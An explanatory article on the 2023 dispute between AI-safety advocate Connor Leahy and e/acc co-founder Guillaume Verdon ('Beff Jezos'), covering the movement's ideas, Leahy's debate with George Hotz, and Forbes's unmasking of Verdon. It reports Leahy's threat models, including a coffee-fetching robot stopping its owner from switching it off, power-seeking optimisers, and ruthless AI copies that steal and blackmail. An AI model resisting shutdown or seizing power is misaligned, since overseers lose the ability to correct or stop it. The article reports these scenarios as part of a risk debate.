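# Connor Leahy and "Beff Jezos" on X in 2023: the quarrel over effective accelerationism that led to their debate

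## Who the two men were, and how effective accelerationism grew

In 2023 Connor Leahy and the owner of a pseudonymous account called "Beff Jezos" quarreled publicly over how fast people should build artificial intelligence. Leahy, who ran an AI safety company in London, thought that AI more capable than humans could wipe humanity out, and he wanted governments to impose a pause. The man behind the account had co-founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), a movement whose members believe technology, above all AI, should progress as fast as possible. Forbes identified him in December 2023 as the physicist Guillaume Verdon, and in February 2024 the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk released a debate between the two men.

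Much of the quarrel took place on X, called Twitter until July 2023, and it had its own vocabulary. Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers, or humanity, want. The name "effective accelerationism" (e/acc) is a parody of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. Many EA members work on risks from AI. People in e/acc called opponents who feared an AI catastrophe "doomers" and those who wanted AI slowed down "decels", short for decelerationists.

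### Leahy, from open models to alarm

Leahy had built language models and given them away before he began campaigning against the race to build bigger ones. In 2019, while a student, he built a system in his dormitory room to train a model similar to OpenAI's GPT-2, when OpenAI was still withholding the full version. In July 2020 he founded EleutherAI with Sid Black and Leo Gao. It began as just a chat server for people who wanted to openly replicate GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger successor to GPT-2.

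The project began after Leahy playfully suggested on another server that someone should try to replicate GPT-3, according to VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open-source OpenAI's GPT-3*. EleutherAI's account of its first year says another member replied, "This but unironically". Leahy still had access to plenty of TPUs, Google's AI chips, from the GPT-2 attempt, though nobody expected to get very far. The group released a large training dataset called the Pile at the end of 2020, the models GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021, and GPT-NeoX-20B, for a time the largest open-source language model, in early 2022.

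This history gave Leahy some common ground with e/acc, whose founders accused safety advocates of wanting to hand AI to a few gatekeepers. EleutherAI still says that its mission is to ensure decisions about AI are not left only to the employees of a handful of companies, which is close to what the accelerationists were asking for. But it also describes the technology as potentially dangerous and links openness to alignment research.

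Leahy's next venture was much more cautious than EleutherAI, which he had co-founded. On 8 April 2022 he, Black and Gabriel Alfour announced Conjecture, a for-profit company in London that would do alignment research on a larger scale. It promised to train and study state-of-the-art models "without pushing the capabilities frontier", to keep its research private by default, and to review each piece before release in case the information could do harm (Conjecture, 2022). The money came from venture capital and from well-known people in technology, including Patrick and John Collison, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried.

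By 2023 Leahy was one of the more visible people warning of existential risk. In March he signed an open letter from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute that asked AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May he signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He also gave long interviews for general audiences, such as Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), released in June. In November he attended the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted.

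### The account, the joke and the name

Until December 2023 the public knew Verdon only as Beff Jezos, a play on the name of Amazon's founder. The movement's other leading voice was "Bayeslord", also a pseudonym, and the two wrote and spoke as co-founders. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, from December 2023, Verdon says that he opened the account anonymously to try out ideas without having to answer for every sentence, and that he had not realised how much guarding his speech had narrowed his thinking. He also says he wanted to counter a pessimism about technology that was spreading in late 2021 and early 2022.

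Verdon and Bayeslord met in Twitter Spaces (now X Spaces), which are live public audio conversations. Theirs began with between five and twenty people at three or four in the morning. The group bonded over mocking effective altruists and AI safety people, whom Verdon called hall monitors, and decided to troll them. Verdon thought that a member known as Zesty had come up with the name "e/acc". Verdon and Bayeslord told this story in a later Space, and diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* is a rough transcript of it.

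Accelerationism was already a current of thought before effective accelerationism adopted the name. It was associated above all with the British philosopher Nick Land, who saw capitalism as a force that would remake society if people let it intensify. The new group kept the word but replaced the menacing tone of the earlier thinking with a cheerful one.

Verdon announced effective accelerationism (e/acc) on Twitter in May 2022, a month after Leahy announced Conjecture, and described it as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* collects some of the replies. Several people asked what on earth e/acc was, and Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, called its adherents "absolutely bonkers". Verdon later admitted that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", a deliberately unserious post.

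A more earnest text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022), followed on 10 July. It derived the case for growth from thermodynamics. It became the nearest thing the movement had to a founding document, although it refers readers to an earlier "original post" by another pseudonymous author, Swarthy.

The founders gave two accounts, in the same conversation, of how much of this they had planned. Bayeslord said they had put a joke label on beliefs that many people in technology already held, and were surprised by how fast it spread. They were too busy to write 50,000-word rebuttals for LessWrong, the forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place, so they posted bare principles and found that vagueness gave critics less to attack. Verdon called e/acc a "memetic warfare weapon of positivity", a culture he had designed by starting from the behaviour he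 wanted to see. People tend to see a design in things that have already worked, and the admission about the first post fits Bayeslord's account better.

There was also a political worry behind the joke. In the Space, Bayeslord described a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on how fragile civilisation might be, and summarised it, very loosely, as recommending global surveillance and a world government. The idea seemed more plausible after the pandemic, and still more so as people like Bankman-Fried gathered money and began trying to influence politics. Bankman-Fried, a prominent supporter of EA until his arrest in December 2022, was also one of Conjecture's first backers.

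### 2023: investors join

The Space took place in early March 2023 (the transcript is dated March 3), and Marc Andreessen's presence made it important. He had co-created Mosaic, one of the first web browsers, and ran the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Asked how he had come to accelerationism, he called himself an "un-ironic accelerationist". He said most accelerationists, left or right, wanted to speed things up to break them, whereas he wanted more technology and economic growth because the main trouble since the 1970s had been stagnation. When growth stops, he argued, politics turns into a fight over who gets what share. He then asked whether that was e/acc, and Verdon told him he had nailed it.

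Andreessen's definition was not specific to AI and did not depend on thermodynamics, so an investor could accept it without having read the *Notes*. That breadth probably helped the movement grow a good deal, but it also made it hard to say later what any given supporter had agreed to.

In the same month, both founders went on the podcast Moment of Zen to argue about AI safety with Erik Torenberg, Dan Romero and Nathan Labenz. The episode, *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate*, runs for more than two hours. According to its chapter list, e/acc's own ideas take up most of the first hour, the pushback begins at 56 minutes, and the case for AI safety begins ten minutes after that. So the founders were already willing to face objections at length, at least in friendly company.

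In a Space that March, the musician Grimes, who moves in technology circles, told the founders that they were frightening people at nonprofits into lobbying for regulation and that powerful people were watching, The New Atlantis reports. Later that month, the Future of Life Institute published the letter that Leahy signed, with more than a thousand initial signatures, many from people who built AI for a living. The letter gave the accelerationists a concrete proposal to oppose.

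By the summer, wealthy men had begun adding "e/acc" to their profiles on X, including Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator. The Irish Times tried to define the term for its readers in September and found many different explanations, some about the laws of thermodynamics and others about generative AI.

Supporters of e/acc differed in their views. Tan, answering a critic, described himself as a moderate Democrat and e/acc as nonpartisan, with technological optimism at its core. Xenogothic, a blogger from the older accelerationist scene, took this in *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) as an open admission that the new movement was centrist. Bayeslord insisted that e/acc was not opposed to people who worked on alignment, which Bayeslord preferred to call reliability engineering. The most extreme view was that it would be acceptable for AI to replace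 humanity. In *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) attributed that view to Verdon, a reading that several commenters disputed, and cited surveys in which perhaps 15% of people with "e/acc" in their profiles shared it. If that figure is roughly right, most people who used the label held milder views than their opponents feared.

On 16 October 2023 Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", an essay of about 5,200 words, on his firm's website. According to 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*, he argued that regulation has demoralised human ingenuity and that the only way forward is to develop and adopt new technology faster, AI in particular. The essay ends with a list of 56 "patron saints" of techno-optimism, including the Beff Jezos account, Friedrich Nietzsche, Nick Land and the fictional John Galt.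 Mother Jones described the essay as the culmination of a worldview that a few anonymous Twitter accounts had started the year before.

### The OpenAI crisis and after

A month later, in November, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within a week. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* describes how the media cast the affair as a battle between effective altruists, who wanted to slow down, and accelerationists, who did not. The Independent likewise described it as a clash between growth and safety. Truthdig reports this only as what some people believed about the dismissal, and it should be taken as no more than that. Still, the story suited e/acc very well, because it presented an online parody of EA as one side of a struggle for the most famous AI company in the world.

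The tone then got worse. By early December, Mike Solana of the technology newsletter Pirate Wires was saying that EA increasingly looked like a cult. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and takes existential risk seriously, compared EA to Nintendo's Luigi and e/acc to Waluigi, Luigi's spiteful double. He complained that e/acc's members treated anyone who disagreed as an enemy and wanted them handled like criminals. Emmett Shear, who had been OpenAI's interim chief executive during the crisis, thought the two camps were mostly the same people. Language Log's *Effective X* (2023) quotes an interview in which he said they differed only over whether it would be a problem if humanity got wiped out.

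By then, politicians and the general press had noticed the movement. At a defence forum that month, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, mentioned "effective acceleration" by name and warned that breaking things was too dangerous an approach to AI. On 10 December, The New York Times published Kevin Roose's report on the movement, headlined "This A.I. Subculture's Motto: Go, Go, Go".

The Beff Jezos account had a modest following. Pirate Wires (2023) put it at 50,000 followers on 2 December, the day after the Forbes article, and argued that Forbes had exposed a man with "so little influence or power". Verdon gave Fridman the same figure and said he had only just reached it when the reporters called. Studio Dirt, writing shortly after the article, put it at 67,100, about a third more, so some of the audience that people later attributed to the account came from its exposure.

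Follower counts are weak evidence of influence either way, because they include critics and journalists and don't show who is reading. In this case, who the followers were mattered more than their number, since two of the best-connected investors in Silicon Valley had put the movement's name next to their own. Pirate Wires was defending Verdon and had reason to play down his influence. Verdon was less modest in his interview with Fridman. He questioned whether 50,000 followers could make his identity a matter of public interest, but also said that many executives at AI companies "really cared what our community thought" about their next move.

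## What Leahy and Verdon each argued in 2023

Reliable sources preserve very few posts from before December 2023 in which Leahy and Verdon addressed each other, so this section compares what each man told other people. Verdon set out his views most fully in the manifesto he wrote with Bayeslord in July 2022, and he spent much of 2023 defending its ideas in live conversations on X. Leahy made his case in interviews and in a 90-minute debate with the hacker George Hotz.

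### Verdon's argument from physics

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* begins with the origin of life. It relies on the physicist Jeremy England's idea of dissipative adaptation, which holds that matter with a steady outside supply of free energy (energy available to do work) can rearrange itself to absorb and use up more of it, and that life may have begun this way. Using up free energy produces waste heat and raises entropy, roughly a measure of disorder. Verdon and Bayeslord concluded that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has become better at capturing free energy.

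They based this on a real result in statistical physics, which they credited to Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks. When a system in contact with surroundings at temperature T follows some path and gives off heat Q, the probability of that path divided by the probability of its reverse is e^(Q/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant. A process that gives off a lot of heat is therefore very unlikely to undo itself. But the formula compares a path only with its own reverse. It doesn't rank all possible futures by how much energy they use, so the manifesto claims much more than the result supports.

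The manifesto treats evolution as a special case of the same tendency, because living things that copy themselves use more free energy. In its account, intelligence works faster than evolution, since an animal that notices patterns in its surroundings can find new resources within its own lifetime. It describes companies and states as "meta-organisms" made up of many people, which compete for resources. Under capitalism, it argues, those resources tend to go to the meta-organisms that are useful to civilisation as a whole. It therefore calls capitalism a form of intelligence, an idea that Nick Land had also emphasised.

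Verdon and Bayeslord argued that markets adapt better than planners, citing the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to its variance in fitness. If half of an economy grows by 2% a year and the other half by 10%, average growth starts at 6% and climbs as the faster half becomes a larger share of the total. Average growth would stay at 6% if every firm grew at that rate. On this view, regulation that makes everyone behave alike would remove the variety that adaptation needs.

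They also thought planners were bound to fail for more ordinary reasons. Regulators see only part of what is happening, and information loses detail as it passes up a hierarchy. Even a government that could watch everything would have to simplify what it saw so that officials could understand it. Corruption at the top could also spoil the whole system.

They concluded from this that people should help the process along. The manifesto describes e/acc as following the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations that capture more energy, most of which lies beyond the solar system. Verdon believed that intelligence would have to move into non-biological forms to get there.

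### Who should control AI

In the Space with Andreessen in March 2023, Verdon applied the point about variance to AI. According to diyhpl.us' rough transcript, he thought people who wanted to slow technology down had the same goal as those who wanted to control it, because nobody can control a system that varies too much. He accepted that more variance meant "more potential for downside", but argued that it also meant more upside. He gave the example of Covid, when China set one policy for the whole country while American states each tried their own and, in his telling, found a good balance much sooner. Likewise, he wanted millions of teams experimenting with AI models instead of 200 researchers in San Francisco.

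The Covid comparison holds only if people can recover from a mistake. A state that chose badly could copy its neighbour a month later, but Leahy was worried about mistakes that nobody would survive to correct.

Bayeslord separately argued for open release on the grounds that when companies keep powerful models to themselves, the gap between their systems and everyone else's gives criminals a strong reason to build powerful models of their own. Bayeslord thought people and institutions would adapt gradually if the models spread, and called this "alpha dissipation", after "alpha", the traders' word for an edge over the market.

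Both founders saw the supply of computer chips as the weak point, since so few companies can make the best ones. Verdon worried that Taiwan would be invaded, and that advocates of AI safety would look for a sensitive point in the supply chain and put their controls there. He said it would be "a very dark future" if Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sold only to approved organisations. He wanted to build a completely different kind of AI hardware that did not depend on the existing supply chain.

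### Whether physics can show that growth is good

The manifesto goes from physics, which describes what tends to happen, to a recommendation about what people should do. The philosopher David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that you can't work out how things ought to be from facts about how they are without a premise about what is good. A reader made the same objection in a comment under the manifesto, imagining a doctor who could treat your mother's cancer but declines because the will of the universe is for her to die and for her nutrients to feed younger living things. Even if everything the doctor said about nitrogen mineralisation were correct, it would be no reason to let her die.

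Free energy is a poor guide to value in other ways too. A forest fire turns stored energy into heat far faster than the living forest would, but that doesn't make the fire more valuable. And if the universe favoured growth as strongly as the manifesto suggests, growth would hardly need a movement on X to support it. Some e/acc supporters replied that nobody can win a fight against the universe, but that would only make resistance futile, not wrong.

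Verdon could give a better reply. One passage in the manifesto makes the case conditional, arguing that people should look for energy beyond the solar system and stop depending on biology *in order to* maintain the special state of matter that is life and intelligence. Read this way, the argument starts from a value most people share, that life and intelligence are worth preserving. The physics only explains how to preserve them, because whatever stops adapting loses to whatever keeps adapting. This fits what Verdon said in the March Space, that he had fallen into nihilism over the eventual heat death of the universe and that understanding the forces that produced life had pulled him out of it.

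The conditional version avoids Hume's objection, but it depends on the prediction that competition will keep producing things people have reason to want, even after some of the competitors are smarter than people. Fisher's theorem can't guarantee that, because fitness in the theorem means only how fast something multiplies, so even a virus can be very fit. Leahy thought the prediction was false.

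### Leahy's case

Leahy set out his reasons on Clearer Thinking in June 2023. He argued that people rather than chimpanzees control the planet because people are more intelligent, and that companies are on course to build machines more intelligent than people. In his view, energy, knowledge and other resources will be useful to such a machine whatever its goal, so by default it will disempower anyone in its way, even if it doesn't hate them.

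Leahy gave the example of a robot told to fetch coffee as fast as possible. It smashes through a wall, and its owner reaches for the off button. The robot can deliver the coffee only if the owner doesn't press the button, so it stops the owner. By 2023, though, Leahy considered this argument old-school. He now thought people wouldn't press the button, because companies' valuations depended on putting AI into everything and hobbyists were running open models on their own computers.

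He also believed that nobody knew how to give a machine the right goal. Training a neural network produces billions of numbers rather than lines of code written by engineers, and nobody could tell from those numbers why a model had given a particular answer. OpenAI's staff had tried very hard to stop ChatGPT from saying bad things, and Twitter users got around their safeguards in about two hours. Leahy didn't blame negligence. A model may be able to explain what its makers want and still not do it when somebody finds the right prompt. He thought the problem was solvable, perhaps in ten years if the greatest physicists gave up string theory to work on it.

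AutoGPT, a program that ran GPT-4 in a loop, was the technology that worried Leahy most. It prompted the model for a plan, carried out the first step (a web search, for instance), fed the result back and prompted it for the next step. Its example goal was to make as much money as possible. AutoGPT was too weak to be dangerous, but Leahy expected systems like it to end the world, and thought only engineering work was needed to make them capable of it.

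When the interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, asked how this would happen, Leahy was reluctant to give a scenario, because people who found a flaw in one scenario tended to dismiss the whole risk. Instead he asked Greenberg to imagine a thousand copies of a mind as able as the mathematician John von Neumann's, with no fear and no mercy, all trying to make money. They might steal, or blackmail their competitors. Greenberg pointed out that this was still a long way from the end of the world. Leahy thought the thousand copies could probably destroy it, or at least start a third world war, and that they would have every reason to make themselves smarter first. The step from a ruthless program to human extinction was the least developed part of his case, though his reluctance to give a scenario is understandable.

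Leahy had released models openly at EleutherAI, but by this time he was much more worried about who might use such models. He told Greenberg that he had met people on Twitter who wanted AI to do as much harm as possible. He called them cults, made up mostly of mentally ill people in their early twenties, and did not connect them with e/acc. He didn't expect them to build a dangerous system, but he argued that if somebody else released one, a safety plan that relied on such people not existing would fail.

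### The debate with George Hotz

In August 2023 Leahy debated George Hotz, whose views were much closer to Verdon's, on Machine Learning Street Talk, where Leahy would later debate Verdon. Hotz had become famous for hacking the iPhone and the PlayStation 3, and was now running an AI start-up. He said he was not e/acc himself, but he regarded it as a philosophically acceptable position and shared its fear of central control. He accepted that superintelligence was coming and that it was dangerous. He was afraid that one person or a small group would have it when he didn't, which would leave him like a chicken on a chicken farm.

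Leahy agreed that a controllable superintelligence in the hands of a sadist could be worse than extinction, but he didn't expect anyone to be able to control one. Unless somebody first solved the technical problem of control, he argued, no superintelligence would work for anyone. There would be many of them, fighting or cooperating with one another and ignoring humans, who would have about as much of a future as horses had once people stopped using them for transport.

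They then argued over whether such machines would seek power. Hotz thought that humans want power because of their evolutionary history, which AI wouldn't share. Leahy answered that a chess program built only to win will usually trade a pawn for a queen because a queen can do more, even though nobody gave it the goal of having queens. This persuaded Hotz that an optimiser would inevitably seek power, but he didn't think it would necessarily *get* power. He argued that a single AI a hundred times smarter than everyone else would take whatever it wanted, but that in a world full of such AIs, each would stop the others.

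This is a better argument for spreading AI widely than any the manifesto draws from physics, and wide distribution might well prevent one machine from ruling the others. Leahy objected that a balance of power among machines might still leave no room for people.

Leahy and Hotz partly agreed on regulation. Leahy wanted a temporary cap on the computing power anyone could use to train a model, and a pause of a couple of years while researchers learned more. Hotz agreed with a cap in principle but thought Leahy's was far too low if it was anywhere near the scale of GPT-3 or GPT-4. Leahy admitted he might be badly wrong about the number, and that GPT-4 by itself had practically no chance of being existentially dangerous. He set the cap low because he thought GPT-4 was a crude way to build AI, so a cleverer method might reach dangerous abilities with the same hardware.

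Hotz proposed limiting each organisation's *share* of the world's computing power instead, to half or perhaps 20%. Leahy said that would be sensible if everybody had equally good software. But he believed more than a hundred actors already had enough computing power to "break the world" if they found the right software.

Leahy asked what Hotz would do if they both discovered that software in their basements. Hotz said he would post it on the code-sharing site GitHub, because otherwise federal agents would come and take it. Leahy then asked who was more likely to kill everyone with it, the government or the "small subset" of e/acc supporters on Twitter who wanted AI to replace humanity. Hotz said the government was more likely to kill everyone, while the e/acc supporters were more likely to kill a large majority. He accepted that open release would give some deadly people a potentially lethal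 technology, but replied that the messaging app Signal also helps terrorists and he still thought it did a great deal of good.

Leahy's question was a direct attack on part of Verdon's movement, though he didn't mention Verdon and specified that he meant a minority.

Much of the remaining disagreement was about whether attack would turn out to be easier than defence. Hotz thought that if anyone could make a doomsday device out of kitchen tools, humanity was finished, and that only a tyranny so complete that he would rather die could prevent this. Leahy answered that nobody knew yet what kind of world they were in, so it made sense to plan for the worlds in which cooperation could still save people. He saw coordination as a technology that people had already improved enormously, and he believed that large numbers of people could agree not to destroy the planet. His case depended on an institution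 that could enforce a worldwide cap without the surveillance that Hotz and the founders of e/acc feared, but he never described one.

Near the end, Leahy said that if anyone could show him how to build an AI that cared about people, he would consider the problem solved and be ready to talk about acceleration again. Hotz didn't think anyone could, and he planned to treat AI as a friend and hope for the best.

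### The September Space

In September 2023, the founders of e/acc faced objections like Leahy's from Liron Shapira, who later started the show Doom Debates. Shapira debated them and other supporters in an X Space, and rereleased the recording on 30 December 2025. In *I Debated Beff Jezos and His "e/acc" Army*, Shapira (2025) says they refuse to allow any exception to the rule that faster technology is always the best bet for humanity. This is an opponent's summary, and Shapira also taunts Verdon as "too chicken" to debate him since.

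The recording lasts almost four hours. Shapira and the others spent the first hour largely on "foom", a runaway process in which an AI repeatedly improves itself, and on when a tool becomes an agent. Someone raised mathematical objections involving ergodicity and eigenvalues. Bayeslord joined after about an hour, and Verdon about ten minutes later. The group then discussed chaos theory and the limits of prediction, hardware constraints, and whether an AI with a galaxy's resources to choose from would bother to exterminate humans. They spent part of the last hour on the off button.

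Judging by Shapira's list of topics, most of the argument was about whether a catastrophe could happen, and little was about whether growth is good in itself. That made the e/acc side easier to defend, because a person can doubt that a program could improve itself without limit, or that anyone can predict what it would do, without believing that the universe has a will.

### The charge that Verdon would accept human extinction

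In early December 2023, Mowshowitz accused Verdon of supporting actions that Verdon himself expected would probably kill everyone, and of thinking this would be good. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the view that advanced AI will kill everyone, understood Verdon much the same way. He wasn't sure what he and Verdon would debate, since they seemed to agree on what each action would lead to and disagree only on whether the outcome was terrible.

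*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* gives this reading some support. It professes "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life, and calls Verdon a post-humanist. It compares people who insist on the human form to those who once put the Earth at the centre of the universe, and argues that humans would never have existed if earlier species had been afraid of what might evolve from them. But it doesn't recommend killing anyone or predict that AI will do so.

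Verdon wrote that consciousness would have to be "transduced" into non-biological forms. He might have meant that people would move their own minds into machines, which many technologists have hoped to do for decades, or that machines would take over from people. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, a sympathetic essay from December 2023, places e/acc in the older and friendlier tradition of mind uploading. Its author had looked for reasons not to adopt the label and found none, and saw the movement as a continuation of the extropian mailing lists, where enthusiasts had discussed uploading, nanotechnology and space travel.

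In the comments on Mowshowitz's post, Verdon's defenders quoted the manifesto's stated aim of preserving consciousness. One of them described e/acc as a belief in "alignment by default", arguing that markets reward what is valuable and human extinction would be an enormous loss by any economic measure, so acceleration wouldn't lead to it. According to this commenter, supporters of e/acc would welcome AI outliving humanity only if people had died out for some other reason, such as an asteroid.

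If Verdon sincerely expected markets to keep AI beneficial, then he wasn't choosing extinction, and Mowshowitz's accusation goes too far. But that expectation is much harder to defend. Markets serve those who have something to trade, and machines that could do all the work and trade with one another might have no use for human customers. The manifesto also says not to worry about unconscious "zombie" intelligences, because conscious ones will have an evolutionary advantage. It offers no evidence for this, though one commenter said there wasn't much evidence against it either. Even if it were true, the conscious beings that survived need not be human.

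The most plausible reading is that Verdon didn't want AI to kill people, but wouldn't have considered it a great loss if conscious machines replaced humanity. His position on this could be unclear. After the debate with Leahy, Mowshowitz complained in *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy* that Verdon should fully own or disown each of his positions.

The survey behind Mowshowitz's 15% figure for supporters who shared the extreme view is hard to trace, and without the question's wording or the number of respondents, the figure is only a rough guide. Participants in *What is up with e/acc*, a discussion on LessWrong, disagreed about what supporters believed. One thought that most of them simply liked new technology, considered rogue AI extremely unlikely, and saw a ban on AI as they would see a ban on penicillin. Another thought that many of them, or at least Verdon, were more interested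 in AI as humanity's successor. Leahy could hope to persuade the first kind of supporter by showing that the risk was larger than they supposed, but with the second kind he would have had to argue about whether humanity was worth keeping.

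## How Forbes identified Verdon, and how people reacted

On the night of Friday 1 December 2023, Forbes published an article by Emily Baker-White, with contributions from Alex Konrad, that identified the owner of the Beff Jezos account as Guillaume Verdon, a former quantum computing engineer at Google who had founded a start-up, Extropic, to build AI hardware. In the Fortune article *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space*, Mollman (2023) wrote that few people had previously known who owned the account.

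### How the reporters made the match

Forbes said its reporters first identified Verdon by comparing details Jezos had revealed about himself with public facts about Verdon. Catalin Grigoras, director of the National Center for Media Forensics at the University of Colorado Denver, also compared recordings of Jezos with talks Verdon had given under his own name.

Verdon described the same events on the Lex Fridman Podcast. A reporter approached him on a Thursday with only part of the story, and then people at Forbes pooled their notes. He says they went through filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, looked at his private Facebook account and contacted his investors, who told him the article was coming and asked what he would do. This frightened him, because investors are the closest thing a founder has to a boss. He had kept his company separate from both his public identity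 and the Beff Jezos account, and the reporters connected all three.

If Forbes described its work accurately, its reporters already had Verdon's name and used the voice comparison to check it. Many people thought instead that software had identified him. Mowshowitz wrote that Forbes had used voice-matching software, and Fridman suggested that the match came mainly from the audio.

### What the voice comparison added

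Forbes reported that the speaker in one recording of Jezos was 2,954,870 times more likely to be Verdon than any other person. That wording probably misstates what Grigoras measured.

Forensic analysts weigh a voice comparison under two hypotheses. According to a guide from OSAC (2023), a forensic standards organisation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, these are that the same person produced both samples and that two different people did. The usual result is a likelihood ratio:

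likelihood ratio = P(the voice evidence, if the speakers are the same) ÷ P(the voice evidence, if they are different)

If Forbes's figure was a ratio of this sort, it means that the similarities Grigoras found would be about three million times more probable if Verdon was Jezos than if he wasn't. It doesn't give the odds that Verdon *was* Jezos. Those also depend on how likely he was to be Jezos before anyone compared the voices:

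odds after the comparison = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The voice evidence was strong largely because of the ordinary reporting that came before it. If the reporters had known only that Jezos was one of 30 million people, the odds on any one of them would have started at about 1 to 30 million. A ratio of three million would have raised those odds to about 1 to 10, or a probability of 9%, and around ten other people might have matched just as well. If biographical clues had already narrowed the field to 100 people, the odds would have started at 1 to 99, and the same ratio would have raised them to about 30,000 to 1.

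The ratio also needs testing, because a system that does well on clean recordings can do much worse on two recordings made under different conditions. An X Space is compressed audio from a phone or headset, while a recorded lecture may come from a good microphone in an echoing hall. The ratio depends on the comparison voices too, since a man will stand out less among people with his own accent.

In an article about the use of such testimony in court, Morrison and Thompson discuss how to test these systems on real data and how to keep an analyst's knowledge of a case from influencing the result. Grigoras and Smith had already pointed out in *Automatic Speaker Recognition, Voice Biometrics, and Forensic Speaker Comparison* (2013) that forensic voice comparison had no internationally accepted standard procedure. A figure given to seven digits therefore suggests more precision than the method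 probably has.

A voice comparison can also count against a suspicion. In 2024 many listeners thought that "Sky", one of ChatGPT's voices, imitated the actress Scarlett Johansson, but an analysis covered in IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match between Scarlett Johansson’s real voice* (2024) found no match. There too, other evidence supported the result, as The Washington Post had reported from documents, recordings and interviews that OpenAI had hired a different actress.

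Verdon soon confirmed that he was Jezos, so the number stopped mattering. It probably served mainly to give Forbes grounds to publish if he had denied it.

### Whether Forbes should have named him

Forbes said it named Verdon because it believed doing so was in the public interest as Jezos's influence grew. The article presented some of Jezos's ideas as extreme, and quoted his claims that institutions had decayed beyond saving and that the media was a "vector for cybernetic control of culture".

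The angriest reply, Solana's *Thot Police*, came the next day. Solana thought Verdon had too little influence to justify the article. He had read some of Baker-White's emails and reported that she and her editors made the public-interest decision together, so he blamed the magazine's technology desk as well as her. He thought the real targets were Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, and he saw the article as a warning to anonymous posters about what would happen if they sided with such men. He was also furious that it brought up Nick Land's embrace of racism in a discussion of e/acc's ideas, since he knew of no post by Verdon that supported the association.

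Part of the quarrel was about the meaning of "doxxing". Defenders of the article said that naming the person behind a prominent account isn't doxxing, and reserved the word for malicious harassment that exposes things like a home address. Early on 3 December (UTC), someone proposed a Community Note that accused Forbes of doxxing and called the practice unethical and sometimes criminal. X attaches these notes to posts as corrections if enough users rate them helpful. Birdwatch Archive (2023), which keeps copies of the notes, lists this one as still needing more ratings.

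Solana thought the dictionary definition supported his view but was a distraction. He wanted to know whether people have a right to take part in public debate anonymously. He accepted that a real-name rule would have benefits, such as getting rid of bots and foreign agents. But he argued that over the previous eight years people had come to face serious consequences for dissenting on subjects from public health to crime, and that anonymous writers had said valuable things that others were afraid to say. He also pointed out that some of America's founders had argued with each other in newspapers under pseudonyms.

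This is a good argument for a strong presumption against naming people, but not for an absolute rule, and other newsrooms have tried to say when exceptions are justified. CoinDesk, which covers the cryptocurrency industry, where many people use pseudonyms, promised to respect established pseudonyms unless there was an "overwhelming public interest" in unmasking someone, and ruled out mere human interest as a reason. Reuters used a broader test when it named the street artist Banksy, arguing that people who try to shape political discourse should be open to scrutiny and sometimes unmasking. The Ethics Centre objected that the public may want to know something without having a right to know it. Verdon was a fair subject by Reuters' test, since he had set out to change how people thought about technology, but CoinDesk's test is much harder to meet.

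Two of Verdon's critics objected to Forbes identifying him. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had taken down his previous blog in 2020 because The New York Times planned to publish his full name. In *Open Thread 305* he wrote that he disagreed with Jezos on the issues but that doxxing was unacceptable. He blocked Baker-White on X, promised not to link to Forbes for at least a year, and said he would never give its journalists an interview. People had excused his own unmasking because he had revealed his real name elsewhere. He hoped that even they would think Forbes had gone too far, because it had run voice recognition software on Verdon's podcast appearances. But the two cases differ less than he thought, because Forbes said it had also used details that Jezos revealed himself.

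Mowshowitz thought Verdon's plans for AI might well kill everyone, but he still told Forbes to stop doxxing people and said that those who did it should at least admit it. He saw nothing wrong with building a reputation under a pseudonym. He said he hadn't seen anyone defend Forbes's decision, although Konrad had done so on X, according to Solana. But Mowshowitz didn't accept the rest of Solana's column. He thought Forbes had fairly described Verdon as wanting growth at the expense of nearly everything else, and he called it gaslighting to say that e/acc was only a funny meme.

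### Verdon's response, and his career

Verdon told Fridman that he wanted to get ahead of the story because he was responsible for a company, and that by then Forbes had him cornered. He gave the magazine an interview. Deana summarised the interview in a newsletter piece, *e/acc memelord Beff Jezos, doxxed*, and thought Verdon seemed in on the joke, admitting that Jezos was over the top partly because that is "what gets algorithmically amplified".

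Verdon confirmed on X that he was Jezos and wrote that the account had given him an outlet because his work was secret. He had founded Extropic around the same time as e/acc, and he said ideas from Extropic's computing research had "definitely influenced the initial e/acc writings". The day after the article appeared, he posted a photograph under his real name, and The New Atlantis reproduced it.

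Solana thought talking to Forbes was a mistake. If Verdon had refused, he argued, the magazine would have had little more than an unverified name, and Verdon would have looked like a victim. Mowshowitz thought owning up was the right strategy, and he seems to have been right. The reporters had already contacted Verdon's investors and had the voice analysis, so silence probably wouldn't have protected him for long.

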